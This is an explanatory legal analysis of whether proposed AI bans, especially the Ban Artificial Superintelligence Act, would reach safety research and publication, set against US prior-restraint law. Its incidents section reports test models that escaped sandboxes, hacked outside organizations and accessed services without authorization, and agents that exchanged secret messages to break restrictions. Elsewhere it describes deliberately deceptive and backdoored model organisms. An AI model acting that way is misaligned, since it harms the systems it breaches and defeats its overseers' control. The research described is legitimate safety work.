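# Legal protection of AI safety research and publication from regulatory bans

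## What separates a limit on deployment from a ban on research?

Legal protection of AI safety research consists of constitutional and statutory rules that keep a government from forbidding people to study artificial intelligence or publish what they learn about it. AI safety research is work to find, measure, explain or reduce dangerous behavior in AI systems. University groups, AI companies and government laboratories all do it. Its legal position matters because some of the laws legislators now propose against dangerous AI cover building a system as well as selling it.

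A deployment restriction applies to putting an AI system into use or making it available to others. A research restriction applies to studying, training, building or testing AI systems, whether or not anyone releases them. A publication restriction applies to communicating findings, methods, code or other information about AI systems. A single loosely worded sentence in a statute can impose all three.

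Everyone in this debate accepts that a legislature may empower an agency to stop some deployments. For example, an agency with the right statutory authority can refuse to let a company sell a chatbot that tells customers how to make a nerve agent. People disagree about what else the agency may do, particularly whether it may forbid the experiment that revealed the danger or the paper that described it.

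### From an idea to a product

An AI model usually starts as a conversation between colleagues. Someone writes the idea up, and someone turns it into source code, the human-readable instructions for training the model. During the training run, computers work through a large body of examples and adjust a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights and a little code make up a working model, and anyone who has the file containing the weights can copy it. The developer tests the model in the laboratory. If it works, the developer's staff may start using it, then outsiders get access, and finally the public uses it.

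Developers can release a model to different degrees. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, release to a restricted group, and hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's servers. Open-weight release goes furthest because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, and cannot take them back.

A rule applies to a step on this path when taking that step triggers a duty or a penalty. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that favors strict control, describes rules covering nearly the whole path. Under what it calls approval regulation, a developer would need government permission before training a model, publishing its weights or offering access to it over the internet. It separately discusses research classification, which would make findings secret, much as US law did with nuclear weapons research.

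In a hypothetical project, three university researchers take a small model and train it to lie about its goals whenever it seems that nobody is checking, to find out whether a lie detector for AI models can catch it. They run the test, write a paper and post their code. Later they also post the weights so that other laboratories can repeat the work.

| Step | What the group does | Rule that would stop it |
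|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Discusses the plan with colleagues | Publication restriction, in an extreme form |
| Paper | Writes up the method and the results | Publication restriction |
| Source code | Writes the training code and posts it | Research restriction on the writing, publication restriction on the posting |
| Training run | Trains the model to deceive | Research restriction |
| Weights | Keeps the file on a university server | Research restriction, if it covers possession |
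| Laboratory test | Tries the lie detector on the model | Research restriction |
| Internal deployment | Nothing, unless members start using the model for other work | Deployment restriction that covers in-house use |
| Release | Posts the weights for download | Deployment restriction |
| Public use | Nothing, though strangers may now run the model | Deployment restriction that covers users |

The order is a simplification, because papers appear at both the start and the end of the path. Some propose an idea that nobody has tried yet. The group's paper reports a test, so a ban on the training run also prevents the paper, even if the ban doesn't mention publishing.

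The line between deployment and research is hardest to draw for internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. Such a system is already doing useful work, unlike one still under development. Internal deployment can last for months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its public release, according to Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. A company whose current model writes code for the next one is using a finished tool and doing research at the same time. According to Kwon and Casper, a law that exempts too little burdens legitimate experiments, and if it exempts too much, companies can label ordinary operations as research.

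### How an agency gets its power

A US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. The statute sets a goal and gives the agency certain tools, such as writing rules or issuing licenses. Lawyers call this delegation. Congress has delegated little power to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Mark and Scher point out that NIST's statute lets it set voluntary standards but gives it no way to penalize companies that don't follow them. If NIST published a standard against training deceptive models, the university group could ignore it.

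The Supreme Court has recently become stricter about the limits of such grants. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" to push power producers from coal toward other sources. The Court held that a step with such large economic consequences needed clear authorization from Congress, and found none. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading, as they often had before. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could restrict open-weight release or classify AI research without a new statute.

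This helps researchers when an agency stretches a vague phrase, but much less when Congress has chosen a broad word. By Mark and Scher's reading, a new statute would not have to list each policy, as long as the policy clearly fell within the power Congress gave.

The reach of a ban on "developing" something depends on how the law defines "develop". Killion (2022), in *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a guide for members of Congress and their staff, explains that a defined term carries its defined meaning wherever the definition applies, even when everyday usage differs. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), which restricts American investment in certain foreign technology firms, defines "develop" as engaging in "any stages prior to serial production", such as design research, design concepts and the testing of prototypes. The US arms-export regulations use nearly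 the same wording in *§ 120.43 Development, production, and related terms; Basic and applied research*, available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

Defining "development" as every stage before serial production, including design concepts, suits a missile, because everyone can identify the day its serial production begins. The definition fits an AI model badly. Producing another copy of a model means copying a file, so almost everything AI researchers do comes before "production". If Congress used this definition in a law that banned anyone from developing an AI system capable of deceiving its operators, a university group's first whiteboard sketch would arguably be a design concept, and the agency could treat it as one under an ordinary reading of the law.

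A ban can also be broad because of how it describes the forbidden system. The Treasury rule bars investment in a covered firm that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or one of any size that the firm intends for military use. A threshold counted in operations would normally exclude the university group, since training a small model takes far fewer. A definition based on purpose or ability doesn't guarantee that exclusion. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their 2026 bill, combines "develop or deploy" with systems that someone could easily modify to show the forbidden capabilities.

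Treasury's drafters evidently saw how broad their wording was, because they added notes to narrow it. A firm that only adapts someone else's model for its own internal, non-commercial use does not count as a developer on that ground alone. But this exception excludes some internal uses, including penetration-testing tools, which security staff use to attack systems and find their weak points. Penetration testing can be safety work, so the exception does not protect all internal safety work.

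Legislators can also narrow a restriction through the verb they choose. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 defines "deploy" to cover only release or access "outside the custody of the developer". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both enacted in 2025, also define the word in terms of making a model available to a third party, though both add separate duties concerning internal use. The university group could train and test under any of these definitions without deploying anything.

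Kwon and Casper explain that the federal bill's ban on non-compliant deployment does not cover systems that never leave the company, which often run with fewer safeguards and wider access than the public versions. Mark and Scher would apply controls even earlier. They compare algorithmic advances to nuclear science and argue that if a government controls only finished models, dangerous knowledge can still spread. A drafter who chooses a broader verb than "deploy" may therefore be doing so deliberately.

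### Why broad words catch safety research

Safety researchers deliberately do many of the things that a law against dangerous AI would most naturally forbid. They try to elicit dangerous abilities from models, because a test can't measure an ability it fails to elicit. Lawmakers want these tests. According to Kwon and Casper, the evaluations in the federal bill would look for "scheming behavior" and for ways a system might escape human control.

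Researchers also deliberately build bad models, which they call model organisms after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which Hubinger and colleagues installed deceptive behaviors in language models and then checked whether the behaviors persisted. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), Lulla, Collins and colleagues shifted leading language models toward antisocial behavior with as few as 36 items from psychological questionnaires. Government scientists use the method too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses models that a team at the UK's AI Security Institute built with passwords and backdoors, so that a particular input changes how the model behaves.

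Training data that looks harmless can still produce a flawed model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained one model only on conversations in which the user gives a correct answer and the model agrees, then tested whether it also agreed with wrong answers, a fault known as sycophancy. An inspector would find nothing objectionable in the training examples. The fault appears in the test, so under a rule that required permission to create a flawed model, researchers would need to know the result before running the experiment.

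It is debatable how much model organisms reveal about ordinary models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that the password and backdoor models probably show little real deception, and that training a model to lie may produce a reflex with no strategy behind it. *How to train your model organism* reports a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that some results depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. This uncertainty weakens any claim that a given experiment was worth its risk. It also makes publication more important, since other laboratories cannot judge a result without the recipe. If a regulator let the university group announce its finding but made it withhold the training method, no one else could check the work.

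Safety researchers also publish how safeguards fail. Developers now combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). To choose those safeguards well, developers need to know how each one fails. But a paper that explains a weakness clearly enough for a defender to repair it may also explain it clearly enough for an attacker to use it. The 36 questionnaire items carry the same risk, because the method takes so few resources that both students and attackers could use it.

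A ban's wording can cover a careful laboratory and a reckless company alike, since both have trained a model to deceive. They differ in why they did it and how well they contain the model. An agency can consider those differences only if the statute allows it.

### Protection by statute and by constitution

Legislators can supply that room with a protective clause, which is statutory text that keeps research, discussion or publication out of a regulator's reach. The usual kinds are these:

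- A limit on authority denies the agency the power to do a stated thing, such as forbidding the publication of research.
- A rule of construction tells courts and agencies how not to read the statute, typically in the words "nothing in this Act shall be construed to".
- An exemption takes a stated activity or person out of duties that would otherwise apply.
- A safe harbor promises no liability to people who meet stated conditions, for example researchers who report a flaw to the developer first.

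A clause's form guarantees little by itself. The Treasury rule's clause beginning "Nothing in this part shall be construed" preserves the government's other powers. An exemption can depend on one adjective, such as "sole" in the European Union's AI Act, which excludes systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think this exemption is meant for work such as model organisms, which would cover the university group. In their view, a company that uses a model to speed up its commercial development should fail the test because that research serves a product.

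A clause that protected only "basic research" might well not cover the university group's project. The arms-export regulations distinguish basic research, done without a specific application in mind, from applied research, done to find a way to meet a recognized need. The group wants to catch deceptive models, so its project looks applied.

A constitution binds the legislature as well as the agency, so no statute can override its protections. In the United States, the First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and courts are especially reluctant to allow prior restraints, which are government orders or licensing rules that block speech before it happens. But researchers may have to go to court to enforce this protection, and it covers the group's paper far more securely than the training run, which a judge may not regard as speech.

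A protective clause can explicitly cover the training run, the laboratory test and the weights, so nobody has to argue about whether they are speech. Its weakness is that a later Congress could delete the protection in the same bill that bans the research. As Killion notes, a statute by default remains in force until Congress repeals or amends it.

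## Which proposed laws would reach AI research or publication?

Several proposals would apply long before anyone releases a model. The main American example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most mental work, and pause work on the most advanced models below that level. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce both.

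### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act forbids

The sponsors say the bill bans developing and deploying superintelligence. The bill also bans lesser systems that show a "precursor" trait, and that ban covers more acts. Del Schlangen, who criticized the bill in the magazine Reason in November 2026, reports that nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, internally or externally.

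The word "possess" would cover a university that stores a copy of someone else's model, and "fund" would cover the foundation that paid for the experiment. The words about internal deployment close the gap Kwon and Casper found in the federal evaluation bill, because a company could no longer avoid the rule by keeping a model in-house.

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Their earlier summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. The release they issued at introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (2026), covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. This helps researchers a little, since a model that only equals people at many tasks no longer qualifies. Under either version, a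 system also counts as superintelligence if it is able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Neither document specifies how to measure these abilities, or whether the human in the comparison is an average worker or an expert.

The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Schlangen's article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) together identify five of them:

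- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth is probably the ability to resist shutdown. When the sponsors announced the bill on September 3, they said it would ban systems with dangerous abilities of that kind.

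The three university researchers who trained a small model to lie could be prosecuted under this list, because they developed a system that deceives humans and possess it for as long as the file stays on their server. If they argued that a small model's lies could never lead to superintelligence, a prosecutor would answer that Congress had already decided the point by including deception on the list.

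Read literally, the deception trait also covers a great deal of ordinary software, including any current chatbot, because these can all tell a convincing lie if a user asks them to play a swindler. A court would have some reason to read "deception" more narrowly, because the literal reading would outlaw nearly every advanced model and leave almost nothing for the bill's separate pause to cover. Casar has also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Still, a researcher deciding whether to start an experiment would have to guess which reading a court would adopt.

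A ban based on a model's capabilities also gives developers a reason not to test for them. If a company tests its model for weapons knowledge and finds some, it creates written evidence that it possesses a banned system. It could avoid creating that evidence by not running the test.

The pause instead applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, about the same threshold as in Treasury's investment rule, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Because staffing depends on money and appointments, the bill's supporters could not promise an end date. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get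 final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call.

The university group's small model would fall far below that threshold. The group would face more legal risk if it had downloaded a large open-weight model and retrained it for a few hours. The retraining would use very little computing, but the result might still count as a system trained above the threshold, because the original developer had already used that many operations.

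Individuals who break the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) defines this as a legal action that dissolves the company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

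The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, without wanting the bad result. That standard puts safety researchers at a disadvantage, because someone who has spent years studying deceptive models would struggle to claim they didn't know a training run might produce one.

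### Research exceptions and publication

The press release issued when the bill was introduced and the earlier one-page summary mention no exception for safety testing, academic research or publication. This is only weak evidence that the bill lacks one, since a summary can omit exceptions. But because verbs such as "develop" and "possess" are so broad, a laboratory would need an exception to study dangerous traits.

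The department's duties seem to require that some testing be allowed. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown. Someone has to possess the model while engineers remove an ability, and testers then have to try to restore the ability to check that the removal worked. Without an exception, that work would conflict with the ban on possession. A court might infer permission for people working under the department's supervision, but the university group couldn't count on the same treatment.

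None of the four verbs refers to writing or publishing. A paper that proposes a new lie detector or discusses how deceptive models might arise would not fall under their ordinary meaning, although the ban on developing the model would leave the university group with no result to report. Posting weights, however, probably counts as external deployment and gives the system to everyone who downloads the file. Source code is harder to classify. If a researcher posted working code for a self-modifying system, a prosecutor might call that part of developing it, and the researcher would probably invoke the First Amendment.

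### The incidents behind the bill

The bill's sponsors rely heavily on events from the summer of 2026. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from third-party evaluators' test environments and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. A Meta model hacked another company after a configuration mistake during testing gave it internet access. MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office cited all of these incidents in its case for the bill.

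Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), also describes an incident involving more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI. It says the agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It adds that people have recently used AI to create new viruses, which it treats as a warning about bioweapons.

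MeriTalk's account is good evidence that a rule triggered by release can come too late. The models did their damage during tests, while no customer was using them, so a law that regulated only sales and public access would not have applied.

The same facts weaken the case for an unconditional exemption for safety testing, because the models got out during tests. But they do not show that governments need to ban the models. The Meta incident, for example, began with a faulty connection, and a rule requiring testers to keep dangerous models off the internet would address that directly. The viruses are better support for a wider restriction, because the danger there is what the model helps a person do, and isolating the model from other computers would not remove it.

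The sponsors also want to hold companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office argues that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep these commitments. The commitments support a pause on the companies' frontier models, but none of the companies proposed barring universities from possessing small deceptive models or foundations from paying for them.

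The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, who supports the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

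The bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before its introduction, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). If Congress doesn't act before its current session ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

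### Casar's narrower ban

Casar has since suggested a smaller bill. In November 2026 he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Reason reports that in an interview released on November 11, he said a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win Republican support.

The reach of a ban on recursive self-improvement would depend heavily on how the law defines the term. Common Dreams describes it as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Schlangen's article describes it as AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and doesn't require that humans be uninvolved. A project in which an engineer approves every change would therefore meet only Schlangen's description. Most companies could have an engineer approve changes, so a law that banned only self-improvement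 without human input might change very little.

When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Schlangen notes that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The operative words are in the bill's precursor list, which covers a system with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

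Schlangen argues that today's leading models already fit that description. The sponsors say in their release that models can automate research to build smarter AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI within research and development.

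This reading is plausible, but a court would not have to accept it. A press release does not determine what a statute means, and "automate" could refer to the whole research process, which would exclude a model that writes code while people choose the experiments. "Greatly accelerate" would be harder for a developer to dispute. If AI use accounts for most of a doubling in speed, a company would struggle to call the acceleration slight, though Schlangen concedes that people could still argue about whether a doubling is great enough.

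A ban of this kind directly restricts laboratory research, and it would also cover some safety work. An AI system that can design and run experiments on lie detectors has many of the skills needed to do the same with stronger models. Banning the capacity to run such experiments would therefore prohibit both uses, while a ban on building a more capable successor could still allow the lie-detector experiments.

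### Restricting better algorithms

In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligence. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a news article from the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes the bill as an attempt to prevent the development of superintelligent systems in the UK and beyond. It is a private member's bill, meaning the government did not introduce it, and such bills rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. Like the American bill, it targets development, so it could apply before a product exists.

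The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, went further in a draft international agreement published in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and prohibits dangerous research. The institute counts research as dangerous if it advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Countries would check the training limits by tracking AI chips and their use. They would implement the research ban through national laws and verify compliance by several methods.

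That definition does not depend on whether anyone releases a model. A method for training a large model across thousands of scattered home computers could be forbidden even if its inventor never built anything dangerous with it, because it would make chip tracking ineffective. The university group's project would probably remain lawful, since detecting deception in a model does not make any model more capable. A safety technique that also made training cheaper would be much harder to classify, and the researchers might not know it did so until they ran the experiment.

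*Why a research ban?* explains the reason for going this far. It appears on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the institute. They argue that a single 2017 paper began the boom in large language models by describing an algorithm that made it practical to train useful AI on specialized commercial hardware. Another advance might make it possible to train powerful AI on ordinary consumer machines. In their view, governments would then need much more intrusive measures to prevent superintelligence, and those measures would fail sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares say they wish this were untrue.

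Their argument explains why a limit on computing power might not be enough, since a better algorithm lets people do more with less of it. It also leads to publication restrictions more directly than anything in the Sanders and Casar bill, because the algorithm in their example spread through a 2017 paper, *Attention Is All You Need*. But the example also shows that such restrictions would be hard to apply. The paper presented its algorithm mainly as an improvement in machine translation. A censor reading it in 2017 would have needed to foresee chatbots, and one cautious enough to stop it anyway would presumably have stopped many harmless papers too.

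### Bills that wait for release

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which US Senator Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, is much narrower. It would require the Secretary of Energy to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program to examine what AI systems can do, how autonomously they might behave and whether they are approaching superintelligence. The program would run for seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

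The bill bans only non-compliant release or access outside the developer's custody, so it would not stop the university group from publishing its paper. Posting the weights would count as release, but the ban would apply only if the small model met the bill's definition of an advanced system.

If a company sends a copy of an unreleased model to an independent evaluator to run on the evaluator's own computers, a literal reading of the bill would count this as deployment, because it gives access outside the developer's custody. The company would then have to comply with the bill before the safety test could begin, but not before its own staff ran tests. This would be a strange result, since independent testers have less reason to overlook problems. A sentence excluding supervised evaluation from the definition of "deploy" would fix it.

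New York state legislators first introduced the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act in 2023. The bill would require licenses for high-risk advanced systems and ban the development and operation of certain others. Because the ban would cover development, a developer could break it without giving anyone access to the model. The legislature did not pass the bill in that session.

The table compares the four proposals that differ most in what they reach.

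| Proposal | Activities covered | Publication | Exception for research | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing or deploying superintelligence; developing, possessing, funding or deploying systems with precursor traits; developing models at or above 10^25 operations during the pause | No verb covers papers; posting weights probably counts as deployment | None in the sponsors' release or one-page summary | Introduced in September 2026 |
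| Casar's ban on recursive self-improvement | Using AI to build better AI | Depends on the drafting | Depends on the drafting | Casar's stated priority for the next Congress |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement | Large training runs; research that advances toward superintelligence or hinders verification | At least indirectly, since nobody could do the research | Work outside the definition of dangerous research stays lawful | Proposal that no country has adopted |
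| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Non-compliant release or access outside the developer's custody | Papers no; posted weights yes, for advanced systems | Work inside the developer's custody needs none under the deployment ban | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 |

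## Can the US government forbid publication of an AI research result?

The government can forbid publication only in a very small class of cases, and most AI papers would fall well outside it. Papers, talks and conversations are plainly speech, though it is less clear that source code and model weights are. US courts presume that the government may not stop speech in advance. In 1979 a judge found that the government had overcome this presumption, and he barred a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. No higher court ruled on the case, so lawyers can still argue about whether the same reasoning would cover another dangerous technology.

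### The presumption against prior restraint

The rule comes from a 1931 Supreme Court case about the Saturday Press, an antisemitic scandal sheet that Jay Near and Howard Guilford published in Minneapolis in the 1920s. The paper accused the police of working with gangsters. A Minnesota law allowed a judge to close a "malicious, scandalous, and defamatory" newspaper unless the publisher could show that its charges were true and that he had printed them with good motives. A judge closed the paper, and the Supreme Court reversed the order by five votes to four.

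In *Near v. Minnesota*, which Teaching American History reprints in edited form, Chief Justice Hughes described preventing "previous restraints upon publication" as the chief purpose of press freedom. A publisher can be sued for libel, but only after publication. Hughes allowed a few exceptions. In wartime the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops, and he also mentioned obscenity and incitement to violence.

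Forty years later, the government asked for an exception to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from continuing to publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of how the United States made its decisions on Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the government in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). In three short paragraphs, the Court held that any prior restraint carries a heavy presumption against it and that the government had not met its burden. The Court did not explain what would have met the burden, and the justices gave their own answers in separate opinions.

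The test that lawyers now quote comes from Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White. Stewart agreed with the government that some of the documents should stay secret, but he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher attribute these words to the Court's unsigned opinion, but only two justices endorsed them. The words still carry weight because the government lost six to three and would have won if Stewart and White had voted the other way.

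Justice Brennan set a harder test. He wanted proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troopship already at sea, and he would have required that proof even for a temporary order while the judge studied the case. He assumed for argument's sake that the government might suppress information that would set off a nuclear holocaust. Predictions that publication "could" or "might" do harm were worthless to him. Justices Black and Douglas would have gone further and allowed no injunctions against publishing news at all. (An injunction is a court order that forbids someone to do a stated thing.)

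White added two qualifications that are important for AI. He objected to the injunction "at least in the absence of" a specific law from Congress authorizing it, so a suitable statute might have changed his vote. He also warned the newspapers that they could still be prosecuted after publishing, even though they had won this case.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

Eight years later, the government had a statute to support its case. In February 1979, freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Progressive, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, had commissioned it to show that official secrecy was futile. The editors sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued the day after it learned of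 the refusal.

It relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which creates a category called Restricted Data. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is restricted without anyone having to classify it, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, pointed out while the case was pending that the government did not need to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

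The Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it lets the government seek an injunction. "Communicates" would cover a seminar or a conversation as well as a magazine article.

Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, 1979. His opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) relies on sworn statements from experts. The physicist Hans Bethe stated that the design Morland described did not appear in the public literature. The magazine answered that any diligent reader could find it.

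Warren accepted that the article probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes heavy industry and a large staff of scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner, and he compared publishing it to publishing troop movements in wartime. He saw no reason why citizens needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

He treated the Pentagon Papers differently because they were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had applied. His second reason misdescribes the earlier case. Justice White wrote in 1971 that he was confident the disclosures would do substantial damage to public interests, but he still voted for the newspapers.

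Warren's central argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage free speech in a way that could be corrected later, but wrongly ruling against the government might lead to nuclear war. This argument is too broad because it applies to any sufficiently terrible outcome, however unlikely. A government lawyer who believed that AI might cause human extinction could use it against almost any paper that made AI more capable. Under Brennan's opinion, that lawyer would lose, because Brennan rejected predictions like Warren's finding that the article "could possibly" help another country.

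The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, warned Warren that similar conflicts would arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, and urged an out-of-court settlement. Warren offered the parties a panel of five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two people from the media, to review the disputed passages. They did not agree, and he issued the injunction the same day.

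In June the magazine asked Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the injunction. Two government reports on the bomb had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos Scientific Library for several years, and both sides agreed that one of them contained all three key concepts. Warren refused. He held that officials had declassified the reports by mistake and that this did not put the secret in the public domain. He also found that newspaper and magazine articles about the bomb were too speculative to have made the secret public.

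Despite the restraint, a newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter that disclosed the design, and the government dropped the case, according to Mark and Scher. The Progressive published the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. *The H-Bomb Case* reports that the magazine had been under the restraint for six months and nineteen days.

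The case settles little. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and Warren ruled before any trial, based on written statements from experts who contradicted each other. He expected the Supreme Court to review his ruling, but the government dropped the case first. No appeals court had ruled by then, so nobody knows whether the "born secret" rule, which is still in the statute, is constitutional.

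### How secrecy works in practice

Mark and Scher offer the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. If Congress followed it closely, a training method that met the statutory definition would be secret as soon as a student wrote it on a whiteboard, and would stay secret until an official declassified it.

The government rarely takes anyone to court for disclosing Restricted Data. A public trial might reveal more than the leak did, so officials prefer to discipline employees quietly. When prosecutors do charge someone over a nuclear leak, they often use the espionage laws instead. Mark and Scher give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the government arrested in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to Israel, some containing nuclear weapons data.

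Controls on physical materials have also supported the Act, because someone who learns how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard. Mark and Scher concede that AI is different, since a person can share AI research and start developing a model from a home computer. An AI secrecy law would therefore depend far more on keeping the knowledge secret. In 1979, before anyone could post a file online, the Press Connection defeated the government's effort to keep information secret by publishing one letter.

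The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to a small part of AI safety research. Researchers sometimes test whether a model will help design a nuclear weapon. If it answers correctly, the transcript contains data on the design of atomic weapons, which fits the Act's definition of Restricted Data whoever wrote it. The researchers could probably publish the model's overall score, but would be unwise to publish its answers.

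The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, codified in the U.S. Code as *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, works through the patent system. The patent office shows sensitive applications to the defense agencies. If an agency head believes disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely, and an order issued during a national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and face a criminal penalty.

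At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a figure of about 50 a year out of 600,000 applications, which is close to the 2020 number but far below the 2024 one.

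Most secrecy orders cover inventions made with government money, so, as the Federation of American Scientists puts it, the government is largely silencing itself. The exceptions are "John Doe" orders, which bind private inventors without government support. The patent office counted 25 of these in 2023 and none in 2024. They closely resemble prior restraints on private people, but apparently nobody had challenged one in court on that ground when the Federation of American Scientists (2013) examined them, so the lack of a ruling doesn't mean that a court would approve.

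The Act applies only to people who apply for a patent. A university that posts its paper without applying gives the patent office nothing to inspect. If the university files first, a defense agency can order it not to publish, under a standard far easier to meet than Stewart's. A laboratory that cares more about publishing than about licensing fees therefore has a reason to post before filing.

### Classification and licensing

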